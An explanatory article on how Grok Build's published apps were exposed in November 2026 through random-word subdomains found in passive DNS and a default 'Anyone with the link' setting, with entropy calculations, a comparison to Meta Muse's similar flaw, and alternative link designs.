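# How Grok Build's share links exposed private apps: the causes Claroc published in November 2026

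## What Grok Build is and how its published apps are reached

Grok Build creates software from a written prompt and can publish it as a web app. SpaceXSI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, makes it. On 10 November 2026 Claroc, which sells security services for AI-built apps, reported that 35,578 published Grok Build apps opened without sign-in and that some held private data, according to *Grok Build* (2026) on the German IT site KIberblick. Three features of the sharing design contributed to the exposure: only a short random phrase kept each link secret, that phrase was in the part of the address that names the server, and the default access setting was "Anyone with the link".

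### The company and the tool

The company behind Grok Build was called xAI, then SpaceXAI, and is now SpaceXSI, as the Italian technology site Punto Informatico notes in *Grok Build svela dati riservati (anche quelli di SpaceXSI)*. The first two names were both in use for a while. In mid-July 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) still wrote "xAI" in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* while quoting the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, on "SpaceXAI".

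Grok Build began as a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks on instruction. SpaceXAI announced it in mid-May 2026, and developers ran it from the command line, inside the folder that held their code. In July a security researcher found that the tool was uploading whole code repositories to storage that the company controlled, as Axios reported in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, and the company stopped the uploads and promised to delete the data. Those uploads involved files on developers' own computers and were unrelated to published apps or their share links.

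The app builder launched on 28 July. According to the launch post on X, users could build fully functional apps and publish them instantly, on a unique domain, without leaving Grok. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reproduced the post in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data*. During the early beta, only subscribers to the SuperGrok Heavy plan could build apps.

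On 19 August, less than twelve weeks before Claroc's report, SpaceXAI opened the builder to every plan, on the web and on iPhones and Android phones. The company's announcement, *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), lists publishing and sharing among the features added since July, although the launch post had already promised instant publishing. The command-line tool kept the same name, so "Grok Build" now refers to both a programmers' tool and a feature that anyone with a Grok account can use from a phone.

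Many of the apps advertised in the August announcement were games, such as a driving game and a trivia game that generates its own questions. The same release also added "connectors", which pull a business's own data into an app and turn it into live dashboards, and a separate store for the keys that an app needs to use other companies' services. Users could copy and adapt each other's published apps, or export a project to the code-hosting site GitHub. Grok Build could therefore make both games and the small internal programs that an office would once have requested from its IT department, and it published both in the same way.

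### From a prompt to a published app

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop wants a shared list of repairs, with each customer's name and phone number and what is wrong with the bicycle. The owner describes this to Grok in a sentence or two. Grok writes the code and shows a working version in the chat, where the owner can try it and ask for changes. Nobody else can open the app yet. SpaceXSI says apps stay private until their creators choose to publish them, and Claroc agrees that publishing takes a deliberate act.

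The owner opens the publishing form to let the staff in. The form SpaceXAI illustrated in August shows the app's web address, an access setting and a cover. The cover is a picture Grok generates for the app, which appears as a preview card wherever someone pastes the link. Grok Build supplies a phrase of random words for the address, which the owner can change. An owner who already has a domain can point it at the app instead.

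The access setting lets the owner choose who may open the app. KIberblick lists the three options that Claroc found in November as "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". In the paid account that Claroc tested, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. The owner of the repair shop wants the mechanics to see the list and has no reason to think hard about the wording, so they leave the setting unchanged and publish. The app goes live under grok.me, the domain that SpaceXSI uses for published apps, and the owner pastes the link into the staff's group chat.

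### From the link to the visitor's browser

An example link is `name.grok.me/repairs`, where "name" stands for the random phrase. Each part of the address serves a different purpose, and the parts are not all sent to the same places.

| Part of the address | In the example | What it does | Part of the DNS lookup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname | `name.grok.me` | Names the server to contact | Yes |
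| Subdomain | `name` | Singles out one app under the shared domain | Yes, inside the hostname |
| Domain | `grok.me` | Belongs to SpaceXSI and serves all the apps | Yes, inside the hostname |
| Path | `/repairs` | Picks out a page on that server | No |

When a mechanic at home taps the link, the phone must turn the hostname into a server's numerical address before it can fetch anything, because computers on the internet reach one another by number. It does this through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many machines. The phone sends the hostname to a resolver, a server that looks up names for other devices. The mechanic's internet provider, an employer, or a company that offers the service to the public may run the resolver.

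If the resolver has looked up the same hostname recently, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it works through the name from right to left. It finds the servers responsible for addresses ending in .me, which give it the location of the servers responsible for grok.me. Those servers give it the number for this app. The phone receives the number and connects to it.

The phone sends the path, `/repairs`, only after it has opened the connection. If the connection is encrypted, as most now are, the path is encrypted too. The DNS resolver never receives the path. Popular AI makes the same distinction in its explanation of the Grok case, saying that the hostname goes through DNS but the path does not.

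The hostname reaches more parties than the rest of the address does. Whoever runs the resolver receives it, and some organisations keep searchable records of the hostnames that devices have looked up, a practice called passive DNS. The owner sent the link to only a handful of people, but when the first of them tapped it, their device sent the random phrase in the hostname to machines outside the group. Nobody in the shop was careless, since a device does this kind of lookup every time it visits a website, unless it has a recent answer stored.

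When the phone's request reaches the server, the reply depends on the app's access setting. If the setting is "Anyone with the link", the server sends the app and the phone runs it. If the setting restricts the app and the visitor has not signed in, the server returns error 401, the web's standard code for a request that needs authentication. An app is sent to the browser as code, and a visitor can read all the code the browser receives, including any names or passwords that the app's pages never display.

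### The secret link

With "Anyone with the link" selected, the repair list has a secret link, which gives access to anyone who has it, so its secrecy is the only protection. The random words in the address are meant to keep it secret. According to Punto Informatico, Grok Build generates addresses at random so that only people who know the exact address can get to an app's data.

Sharing this way is convenient. The mechanics need no account or password, and the owner does not have to collect e-mail addresses or keep a list of who is allowed in. A temporary worker who joins on Saturday gets access from the same message as everybody else. The link opens on any device with a browser. For a game or a price calculator, this has hardly any downside, because its maker would be pleased to have strangers use it. SpaceXSI built much of the product around sharing links, with the preview cards and with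 banners for apps that users share on X.

SpaceXAI also presented the secret link as a middle level of privacy. In August it listed the choices as "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet", a slightly different list from the one Claroc met in November. The wording suggests that "anyone with the link" is a smaller group than "the whole internet", which is true as long as the link stays among the people the owner had in mind. The server does not enforce that limit, because it cannot tell whether a request comes from a mechanic who got the link from the owner or from a stranger who came across it.

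With logins, each mechanic would have their own account, so the owner could close one without affecting the others, and the app could record who had changed an entry. A secret link allows neither, and anyone who is forwarded the link gets the same access as the sender. To shut out a mechanic who leaves, the owner has to move the app to a new address and send that address to everyone who remains, or replace the secret link with one of the stricter settings.

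Like a password, a secret link works for whoever knows it, and a long random string in a link is harder to guess than most of the passwords people choose. A secret link can be a sensible design when the secret is long enough and stays out of other people's records. But software handles addresses differently from passwords. A login form hides the password as the user types it, and a well-built service stores only a scrambled version. The browser shows an address in plain view and saves it in the browsing history, often on the user's other devices too. Chat programs fetch the address to draw a preview, and its hostname goes to DNS. Popular AI points out that people also forward links and that search engines may index them. None of this is a fault in the software, because addresses are meant to let machines find things.

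In *Grok-Apps offen*, the consultant Januschewsky (2026) writes that a cryptic address is not a password. He compares the arrangement to a hotel that gives every guest a room number and leaves the doors unlocked unless the guest thinks to lock them. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and in one respect it understates the risk. A hotel doesn't rely on room numbers to keep people out, whereas a secret link has to serve as both address and key, so anyone who learns it can open the app.

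### Authentication and authorization

To enforce the two stricter settings, "Invited users" and "Only you", a server has to check who a visitor is (authentication) and then what that visitor is allowed to see or do (authorization). For "Invited users", it must identify the visitor's account and then look for that account among the people the owner invited. For "Only you", it must identify the account and check that it belongs to the owner.

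People often confuse the two checks because a sign-in page seems to perform both. If the repair list has a button for signing in with Google, Google confirms that a visitor who uses it controls a certain Google account, but Google doesn't know who works at the shop. If the app then lets in everyone who signs in, it has authenticated its visitors and authorized all of them. For the customers whose phone numbers are on the list, that is much the same as having no sign-in, except that there may be a record of who visited.

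Authorization can also differ by action. The owner may want mechanics to be able to mark a repair as finished but not delete a customer's record, so the app has to check whether each account is allowed to take the action it attempts. Popular AI adds that the check has to cover the underlying data as well as the screen that visitors see. Hiding the delete button from mechanics does not stop the database from accepting a delete request sent from a mechanic's account.

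In these terms, a secret link provides a kind of authorization without authentication. Anyone who obtains the link has permission to open the app, because nothing checks who they are.

Access to a Grok Build app can be checked in two places. SpaceXSI's servers enforce the access setting before any of the app's code reaches the visitor. A sign-in page inside the app is part of the code Grok wrote, so it protects the data only as well as that code does. If an owner asks Grok for a staff login and then publishes with "Anyone with the link", that login is the app's only check, though the owner may well believe there are two.

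## The four-word phrase and how hard it is to guess

The random phrase in a Grok Build link has to serve as a key, so how hard it is to guess depends on how many equally likely phrases the software could have produced. The Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, in *Grok случайно открыл доступ к внутренним данным SpaceXSI и тысяч пользователей* (2026), describes random combinations of four words, while Punto Informatico describes two or more random words. Owners can change the phrase, so its length probably varies between links.

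The four-word phrases are said to have at most 38 bits of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random value is. This upper limit is unconfirmed. Neither 24 Канал nor Punto Informatico gives the figure, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing how SpaceXSI's software picks the words.

### Counting in bits

A fair coin has two equally likely results, and one toss is worth one bit. Every further toss doubles the number of possible sequences and adds another bit, so ten tosses give 1,024 sequences and ten bits. In general, if a process picks one of N equally likely values, its entropy H in bits is

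H = log₂ N

which is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach N.

Diceware, a well-known method for making passphrases with dice, shows how this works for words. The user rolls five dice, which can fall in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways, and each result points to one word on a public list. One word is therefore worth log₂ 7,776, or about 12.9 bits. The rolls for the second word do not depend on the rolls for the first, so the possibilities multiply and the bits add up. Four words allow 7,776⁴ phrases, about 3.7 quadrillion, and are worth 51.7 bits. (The example is only arithmetic. Diceware's list has no known connection with the words Grok Build uses.)

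This calculation assumes that the person guessing already has the word list and knows how the phrases are made. Diceware can publish its list without weakening anyone's passphrase because all the uncertainty comes from the dice. The same assumption is sensible for a web service, because its users see new phrases every day.

Working backwards, 38 bits correspond to 2³⁸ equally likely phrases. That is 274,877,906,944, or about 275 billion.

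### Why the figure is a maximum

The short formula holds only if every phrase is equally likely. When some are likelier than others, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each phrase. Take a toy generator with four possible phrases. If each comes up a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it falls to 1.75 bits, because someone who always guesses the first phrase will be right half the time. Uneven choice can only lower the result, so the number of possible phrases sets a ceiling. A generator that favoured certain words would fall below it.

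A phrase that the owner chooses can be much easier to guess. If the owner of the bicycle repair shop replaces the random words with the shop's name, a customer could guess the new address on the first try, even though it is as long as the old one. Entropy describes the process that produced a phrase, so nobody can work it out from the phrase alone. Four common words picked at random may be harder to guess than four rare words from the owner's favourite song.

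### How 38 bits compare with other secrets

Software often labels things with a universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit value written as 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. In a version 4 UUID, six bits are fixed to mark the version and format, and the other 122 are random. A 2026 guide to sharing AI chats securely, on the developer site Noqta, recommends slightly more for the secret part of a link, at least 128 random bits.

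| Secret | Equally likely values | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit bank card PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Phrase at the reported Grok Build maximum | 275 billion | 38 |
| Four Diceware words | 3.7 quadrillion | 51.7 |
| Version 4 UUID | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 122 |
| Noqta's minimum for a share link | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |

The last column makes the differences look smaller than they are, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A version 4 UUID has about three times as many bits as a 38-bit phrase, but those 84 extra bits mean there are roughly 2 × 10²⁵ possible UUIDs for every possible phrase.

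Noqta's guide is one site's advice to programmers and carries less weight than a formal standard, but its minimum is close to what an ordinary random UUID provides. The guide warns against building the secret from a user's ID, a conversation's ID or the time of creation. A string made that way can look random but have very little entropy, because an outsider may know those inputs or be able to narrow them down. The guide's sample code uses 192 random bits, well above the minimum, in a 32-character string.

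### Why 275 billion possibilities can be too few

How much entropy a secret needs depends on what else protects it. A bank card PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but it works because a thief also needs the card and the bank blocks the card after a few wrong attempts. A secret link has fewer protections. It requires no second item such as a card, and a wrong guess does not count against any account because the guesser has not claimed to be a particular user.

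A link is easier to guess when many others are valid too, provided the guesser doesn't care which app they reach. Someone who wants the repair shop's list has to find one particular phrase, while someone who would accept any app can succeed with any valid phrase. If there were a million possible phrases, a single guess would have a one in a million chance of finding the repair shop's list, but with a thousand live links it would have a one in a thousand chance of finding some app. When a service keeps all its links in the same space of phrases, each doubling of the number of live links makes this kind of guessing one bit easier, which means it takes about half as many guesses. The protection therefore weakens as the product becomes popular. Owners can't prevent this by being careful, because the added risk comes from other people's apps.

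A secret link may also stay valid for months, which gives a guesser much more time than a texted login code that expires within minutes. The repair list stays at its address for as long as the shop uses it, and possibly long after the owner has forgotten about it. Noqta's guide treats automatic expiry as the most effective single control on share links and gives 30 days as an example, with permanent links available only to users who ask for them. Expiry suits a shared chat better than a working tool, since the mechanics would lose access to their repair list every month.

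A service can partly compensate for a guessable address by limiting how many addresses a visitor may try. This slows guessing, but the service has to distinguish guessers from the many visitors who mistype an address or follow an old link. A long random secret does not depend on such a limit, which is the main reason to prefer one when the extra characters add so little inconvenience.

### The case for words

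Words are easier to use than a string of hexadecimal digits. The repair shop's owner can read four words out across the workshop or over the phone, and a mechanic can type them on an old computer without checking each character. Mistakes are easier to notice. People can also recognise a phrase they have seen before, which helps when several links are in the same chat.

A link would need ten Diceware words to reach Noqta's 128 bits, and few people would want to dictate one that long. Random letters and digits are more compact. Hostnames ignore capitalization, which leaves 36 characters to choose from, each worth about 5.2 bits, so 25 characters would be enough. That fits easily in one hostname label, which can hold up to 63.

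Whether readability is worth the lost entropy depends on how people share links. The owner in the example pasted the address into a group chat, and the mechanics tapped it. They would have done the same with 25 random characters, probably without reading them. Words help most when somebody has to say, remember or type the address, so they are much more useful for a shop's public booking page than for a private list that staff open from a message.

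If the server makes visitors log in and checks each account, the address no longer has to be secret and can be as short and readable as the owner likes. *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives an example from Claroc's comparison test of ChatGPT, whose app addresses may also end up in outsiders' records. ChatGPT's sharing panel was set to the equivalent of "Only you" by default, so a stranger who had the address still could not open the app.

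That reply is convincing for the repair list but weaker for a trivia game, where a login would only put off players. For apps in between, an owner who chooses a secret link for convenience is relying on the phrase being hard to guess, so the service that generates it has good reason to make it long.

### Guessing a link and finding one

Entropy measures how hard the phrase is to guess, so it doesn't matter once someone can read the phrase in a record. A 122-bit identifier in that record would be as easy to copy as a 38-bit phrase.

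The reports on Grok Build describe this second situation. Claroc found the app addresses in bulk in passive DNS databases, according to henry. *L'agent de codage Grok Build divulgue une multitude d'informations confidentielles*, on the French developer site Developpez.com, says the method was passive enumeration, which means compiling a list from existing records, and involved no break-in.

The phrase's low entropy is therefore a design weakness that SpaceXSI would have reason to fix even if no outside record of the links existed. But it does not explain how Claroc reached these apps. A ten-word phrase in the same part of the address would have entered the same databases, and with the same access setting the apps would still have opened.

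## Why the phrase's place in the address mattered

Claroc could read the random phrases in passive DNS because Grok Build puts them in the hostname, to the left of grok.me. Punto Informatico treats this as the central mistake and writes that it completely defeats the purpose of random addresses. Google's Gemini instead uses the same hostname for all its links to shared chats and puts the random part after it, in the path. Someone who finds that hostname in a DNS record learns only that someone used Gemini.

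### Opening the two kinds of link

Suppose two services each publish the bicycle shop's repair list and protect it with the same random phrase. Both addresses here are invented:

- `amber-canoe-violet-drum.example.com`
- `share.example.com/amber-canoe-violet-drum`

The first address uses Grok Build's layout and the second uses Gemini's. They look equally private in a group chat, and the phrase is equally hard to guess in both.

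When a mechanic taps the first link, the phone sends the phrase to a DNS resolver as part of the hostname, before any of the repair list has loaded. Obscurity doesn't protect the address at this step, because a resolver can't have a stored answer for a name that nobody has used before and has to forward the query.

The phone then connects to the server over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. One machine often serves many sites, so the phone first sends the hostname of the site it is requesting, and the server replies with a certificate that proves its identity. A newer extension to the protocol can hide the hostname, but the phone usually sends it unencrypted, so whoever runs the café's wifi can often read the phrase as well.

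With the second link, the resolver receives only `share.example.com`. The phrase travels inside the encrypted connection, so the wifi operator can see that the phone contacted the sharing service but not which list it opened.

Other websites may also receive the hostname. Many apps load fonts, maps or pictures from other companies' servers, and the browser's request usually includes the address of the page that needs them. By default, current browsers shorten that address to the hostname when the request goes to a different site, which removes a phrase in the path but not one in the hostname.

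| Who or what may obtain the phrase | If it is in the hostname | If it is in the path |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | Yes | No |
| Passive DNS archive | Possibly | No |
| Operator of the visitor's network | Usually | Only if it can decrypt the traffic |
| Other sites that supply fonts or maps | Usually | Usually not |
| The sharing service's server | Yes | Yes |
| The visitor's browser history | Yes | Yes |
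| Anyone who receives a forwarded link | Yes | Yes |

### How one visit leaves a searchable record

DNS resolves particular names but does not normally give outsiders a list of all the names under a domain, so a designer might reasonably expect a random subdomain to stay unknown to anyone who hasn't received the link.

Passive DNS makes such a list possible. Some resolver and network operators send copies of DNS answers to an organisation that stores them. A typical record contains the hostname, the numerical address it led to, and the dates when the collector first and last saw it. It usually omits the device that asked, so the mechanic's visit to the repair list stays anonymous, but the archive keeps the hostname, which is enough to open that list.

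Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Meta Muse* that these archives exist to help people analyse attacks and phishing. DNS gives only the current answer, so an investigator who wants to know where a fraudulent site was running last month needs a stored copy of the earlier answer. For most websites the record does no harm, because a bank or a newspaper wants people to know its hostname. It becomes a problem when a service relies on a secret hostname to keep strangers out.

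KIberblick writes that the names of Grok Build apps end up in passive DNS databases after the first visit. That is slightly too strong as a general rule, because a database contains only lookups from the networks that supply it, so some hostnames will be missing. But owners have no practical way to tell which resolver each visitor's device uses or whether the resolver's operator shares records, so they have to assume that one visit is enough to put an app's name in a database.

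That visit can come from the owner's browser, which looks up the hostname when the owner checks that the app works, or from a chat program, which looks it up when it fetches the page to draw a preview. So the phrase may be in an archive before the first mechanic taps the link.

Encrypted DNS, which some phones and browsers now use, stops the wifi operator from reading the query on its way to the resolver, but the resolver still has to read the hostname to look it up.

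Moving the repair list to a new address only helps for a while, because the new hostname goes through DNS the first time somebody opens the list and can then enter the same archives.

According to Cornelißen, hostnames also appear in monitoring tools, certificate transparency logs and the logs of proxies (machines that relay an organisation's web traffic). Certificate transparency logs publicly list the certificates that websites use for HTTPS, so that site owners can notice certificates somebody else obtained in their name. If a host gets a separate certificate for every app, each app's hostname appears in those logs, possibly before anyone has visited it. A host can avoid this by using a single certificate for all the names under its domain, but that doesn't affect passive DNS.

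### The same flaw in Muse

Claroc had reported the same problem three weeks earlier in Muse, a Meta AI agent officially available only in the United States and Canada. Cornelißen lists the Muse report as "GhostShares", and KIberblick lists the Grok Build report as "GhostShares 2", so the Grok Build investigation was the second in a series.

When someone shared a Muse conversation, Meta's software gave it a subdomain made from the conversation's title and a random identifier, as in the invented address `kitchen-renovation-quotes-7c3e91.example.com`. Claroc found more than 6,800 such links through passive DNS, without having to guess any of them (Ofonagoro, 2026, *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*).

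Claroc opened several hundred of the pages. Cornelißen writes that most were harmless, such as event calendars and small firms' offers. But others included a business owner's loan application, a company's holiday schedule with employees' names, and notes for a confidential talk with a recruiter. Claroc described these only by category and had no indication that anyone had misused the links.

Muse offered no way to share a conversation with named people only, so users who wanted to send one to a single colleague had to put it on a public page. People who published apps with Grok Build could choose stricter settings, but many left their apps open.

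Claroc reported the flaw on 8 October through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security problems, and published its findings on 18 October. The technology site Ars Technica covered them on 20 October. When its reporter asked Meta for comment, the company said it would suspend sharing and review how easily the links could be found. In a check the same day, none of 40 previously open pages loaded.

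Two days later David Singleton posted an update on X on behalf of Muse (reproduced by Popular AI). He said a design flaw had made the addresses of some "shared artifacts" discoverable through passive DNS, and that "we disabled sharing immediately". He credited an unnamed security researcher who had published details earlier that week, which fits Claroc's report. "Immediately" is fair if he was counting from the press coverage, but Claroc had reported the flaw to Meta twelve days before the suspension.

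News reports differed on which part of the hostname caused the exposure. Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) attributes it to the conversation titles in the subdomains. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) points out that both the title and the random identifier could appear in searchable DNS records. TechSpot's account explains more, because the titles made interesting conversations easier to pick out, but the links would have been in the archives even without them. Grok Build's default hostnames, for example, contain random words and no title, and Claroc found them in the same way.

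The titles did cause a separate problem that outlasted the shared pages. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) notes that the addresses remained in the DNS records after Meta suspended sharing. Meta could close the pages, but it could not control copies of the hostnames in other organisations' archives. A title that mentions a loan or an illness can reveal private information even when the link no longer works.

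A random Grok Build phrase reveals nothing about the app once the app is closed. But if the owner replaces it with something descriptive, such as a client's name and the word "layoffs", the address leaves the same kind of lasting record as a Muse title. A readable address makes an app easier to find in a busy chat, but it is a worse choice than a random one for private material.

Claroc summed up the Muse problem by saying that "a hostname is not a secret". Cornelißen therefore advises people who build sharing features to put identifiers in the path and leave titles out of the address.

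### What a path leaves exposed

Even a random phrase, when it is in the path, is part of a link that people can forward and browsers save in their history. On a computer shared by the whole workshop, a customer or a temporary worker could find the link there weeks later. A browser extension with permission to read the addresses of visited pages can also collect it automatically. HTTPS protects the path in transit between the browser and the server, but it doesn't protect copies at either end.

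Some employers install software that decrypts HTTPS traffic on the devices they manage, usually to look for malware or leaked documents. Their proxy logs can then contain complete addresses, including the paths. A mechanic who opens the repair list on a partner firm's laptop may leave the secret in that firm's logs.

People also publish full links by accident when they submit them to public scanning services, which open a suspicious page and report what they find. Claroc found more than 75 stored Muse pages on one such service, according to Cornelißen. Moving the identifier into the path would not have protected those pages, because a scanner receives the whole address.

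Search engines work with whole addresses too. Fortune (2025) reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. The chatbot's share feature had created a unique link for each conversation, and the company had published the links on Grok's website, where search engines could access them. Some of the conversations included medical questions and business details, and at least one contained a password. Because the links were on a public website, a search engine could have followed them wherever the random part was in the address.

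Shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, turned up in Google's results in July 2026. Cornelißen says those links had already appeared on public pages, whereas a recipient could expose a Muse link just by opening it. The main practical difference between the two layouts is that a secret hostname can become public through normal use, even if everyone who has the link keeps it to themselves, while a link with its secret in the path usually becomes public because a person or program passes on the full address.

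Website operators often try to keep pages out of search results with a file called robots.txt, which lists addresses that search engines' software should not fetch. Muse had one, but it didn't really protect the shared conversations, because following it is voluntary and it doesn't control who can open a page. It also doesn't affect passive DNS, which records the lookup without fetching the page.

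### Why app hosts use subdomains

Giving each app its own hostname helps stop one app from reading another's browser data, a protection SpaceXSI would lose if it moved all the apps to one address. Browsers separate websites by origin, which consists of the protocol (usually HTTPS), the hostname and a connection number called the port. Code from one origin can't normally read what a site with a different origin has stored in the browser. The path is not part of the origin, so two pages on the same hostname usually have the same origin.

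A host might put every app on `apps.example.com`, with the repair list at `/repairs` and a stranger's trivia game at `/trivia`. To load faster, the repair list saves a copy of the customers' phone numbers in the mechanic's browser. If the mechanic then plays the trivia game in the same browser, the game's code can read the saved numbers and send them to its author, because the browser treats both apps as parts of one site.

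If the apps are at `repairs.example.com` and `trivia.example.com`, the browser keeps their stored data apart and the game can't read the numbers. Cookies, the small pieces of data that sites use to remember visitors, need another precaution because a site can sometimes set one for a whole domain. Browsers refuse such cookies for domains on a public list of those whose subdomains belong to unrelated people, so a host that lets strangers publish apps should add its domain to the list.

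Anyone with a Grok account can publish an app, and many owners can't read the code Grok wrote for them, so this separation is useful even when nobody intends harm. It also helps that published apps are on grok.me while Grok itself is on grok.com, because an app's code then runs on a different site from the one that handles Grok accounts.

A shared Gemini chat is mostly text, which Google's own page can display without running a stranger's program, so using a common hostname carries less risk than it would for apps. Gemini's links put the random part in the path, but that doesn't mean Grok Build should put all its apps on a single hostname.

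### Keeping the separation without a secret hostname

A host can give each app its own hostname and put the secret in the path. The repair list might have the hostname `app-5120.example.com`, which nobody needs to hide, followed by a path that contains a long random string. Capital and lowercase letters count as different characters in a path but not in a hostname, so 22 random letters and digits in the path are enough to reach Noqta's 128-bit minimum.

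When a mechanic opens the link, the browser sends only `app-5120.example.com` to DNS. A passive DNS archive may record that hostname, but a stranger who opens it gets an error page because the request lacks the secret. The mechanic's browser sends the secret inside the encrypted connection, so the server returns the app and a cookie that works only for this hostname. The browser then sends that cookie as proof of access when the app requests pictures or customer records.

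The server has to make this check for every request. If it protected the front page but returned the customer records to anyone who requested them from the hostname, the secret in the path would protect very little.

This arrangement also makes secrets easier to replace. When a mechanic leaves, the owner can cancel the old secret and send a new link with the same hostname. The server must stop accepting cookies it issued for the old secret, or the former mechanic's browser could still open the app. Because the hostname stays the same, the remaining mechanics keep any settings the app has saved in their browsers, and the new secret never goes through DNS.

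A separate secret in the path would work equally well on any domain. Owners who connect their own domain would benefit most from it, because customers could guess an address such as `repairs.shop.example`.

Another option is to put the secret link on the service's main website and display the app inside a frame, a part of the page that loads its content from elsewhere. The app's code comes from a separate hostname, so the browser still keeps it away from the main site's data and from other apps. But the browser has to look up that hostname too, so a stranger could find it in passive DNS and try to open the app directly. To prevent this, the server behind it must refuse any visitor without a short-lived pass from the main page.

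Both designs make links longer, but the owner of a public booking page or a trivia game could leave out the secret and use a short hostname.

A secret in the path can still leak with the full link, so Cornelißen recommends logins, expiry dates or revocable access tokens for real protection.

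## The default sharing setting and the login checks

Grok Build already had two settings, "Invited users" and "Only you", that would have kept strangers out even if they knew an app's address. But in the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing form defaulted to "Anyone with the link", so an app published without changing that setting was open to anyone who found its hostname in passive DNS.

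### The publishing form

The form covers the app's publication status and its access setting separately. SpaceXAI's August announcement illustrated the form with a sample app whose status was "Not published" but whose access setting was already "Anyone with the link".

That agrees with what Claroc found almost three months later. Claroc described the form in November, but people had been publishing apps since late July, and the picture suggests that these earlier publishers saw the same setting. On its own, it is weak evidence about the default, because whoever drew it could have picked any of the options, and an open link suits a sample app made for display.

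SpaceXAI's August list of sharing options had "the whole internet" where Claroc's November list has "Invited users", and the company did not explain how "the whole internet" differed from "anyone with the link". SpaceXAI may have revised the options by November, or it may have described them loosely in August.

The difference matters for a tool like the bicycle shop's repair list. With the November options, the owner can give access to only the mechanics. If the August list of options was complete, the owner had to either keep the repair list to themselves or let anybody with the address open it. A repair list that only the owner can open is no use to a workshop, so even a careful owner might have chosen the secret link.

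Even in November, using "Invited users" took more work than pasting a link into a group chat, so an owner who read all three options still had a reason to prefer the link.

### SpaceXSI's defence and Claroc's reply

SpaceXSI defended the design in a statement to the press. 凤凰网科技's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026) reports the company as saying that Grok apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts start at "Only you". According to henry, employees have to change the setting themselves to open an app to others. Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) says the company disputes Claroc's conclusions about the publishing process.

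Claroc replied that the extra clicks protect nothing if the form has open access selected at the end of them, according to KIberblick.

Both accounts can be true. SpaceXSI's first point is about the time before publication, and Claroc doesn't dispute it. SpaceXSI's second point is about the number of steps, while Claroc's complaint is about the setting already in the form when the owner reaches it. Confirming the decision to publish several times doesn't create a list of team members. henry distinguishes between whether an app is private before publication and who can open it by default afterwards.

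The steps prevent someone who is trying out an idea in the chat from putting it online with a stray tap, so Januschewsky overstates his case when he writes that several steps only lengthen the time during which people fail to pay attention. But the owner of the repair shop wants to publish and presses each button on purpose, and can go through every step without thinking about who should be able to open the list.

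SpaceXSI's third point is about different accounts from the one Claroc tested. If the company's statement is accurate, the form defaulted to "Only you" for its employees and to "Anyone with the link" for at least some paying customers, so SpaceXSI could give different accounts different defaults. This makes the point an awkward defence of the customers' default. A company has obvious reasons to protect its internal documents, but a customer who runs a clinic or a repair shop also handles information that other people expect to stay private.

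Januschewsky asks how Claroc could have found 24 open staff apps if staff accounts start at "Only you". He thinks either employees deliberately shared confidential material with the whole world, or the default was not what the company said. There are other explanations. An employee may have built an app in a personal account or, if SpaceXSI introduced the stricter default after the launch, published the app before that change. Or an employee may have switched to "Anyone with the link" so that colleagues could open the app, without considering that outsiders could open it too.

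SpaceXSI could probably use its own records to tell these cases apart, but outsiders can't. If the last explanation is right for some of the apps, a stricter default would not have been enough to protect them, because their creators had already overridden the default for convenience.

Claroc has a commercial interest in the dispute and advertises its own services at the end of its report, as KIberblick points out. But any paying customer could easily check its claim about the form, and SpaceXSI's reported statement doesn't contradict it. The main uncertainty is whether free accounts started with the same setting, since the finding comes from one paid account.

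### Misconfigured or chosen

Journalists disagreed about what to call the cause. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, attributed the exposure to "a flaw" in the tool. The summary line above Fadilpašić (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount of confidential data*, gives the cause as "default options". According to henry, some users on X argued that people had opened up their own apps, while others blamed Grok's permission settings.

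A setting is misconfigured when it differs from what the person responsible for it wanted. By that test, "chosen" describes SpaceXSI's default better than "misconfigured". The company's own illustration showed the same setting in August, and when Claroc criticised the setting in November, the company defended the publishing process and did not call the setting a mistake. The different default for employees, if the company described it correctly, also suggests that someone had considered which default each group should have. None of this means that SpaceXSI wanted private records online. It had built the product around sharing, and an open link makes sharing easy.

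"Misconfigured" does describe the repair list. Its owner wanted to give the mechanics access but gave it to everyone who had the address. The strongest point in SpaceXSI's favour is that the owner could have prevented this, because the form offered stricter options under fairly plain names.

An owner may understand the words "Anyone with the link" and still not know that strangers can find the link through DNS. An owner who doesn't know this makes a deliberate choice only in a limited sense by leaving the option in place.

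There is a reasonable case for an open default. People usually publish things so that others can see them, and most of the open apps Claroc found were games, calculators and landing pages. If the form had started at "Only you", someone who made a trivia game and sent it to friends would have gotten complaints that it didn't load. Many of these creators would have picked "Anyone with the link" anyway, so the share of live apps that opened without sign-in, 94.7%, doesn't show how many owners left the setting alone.

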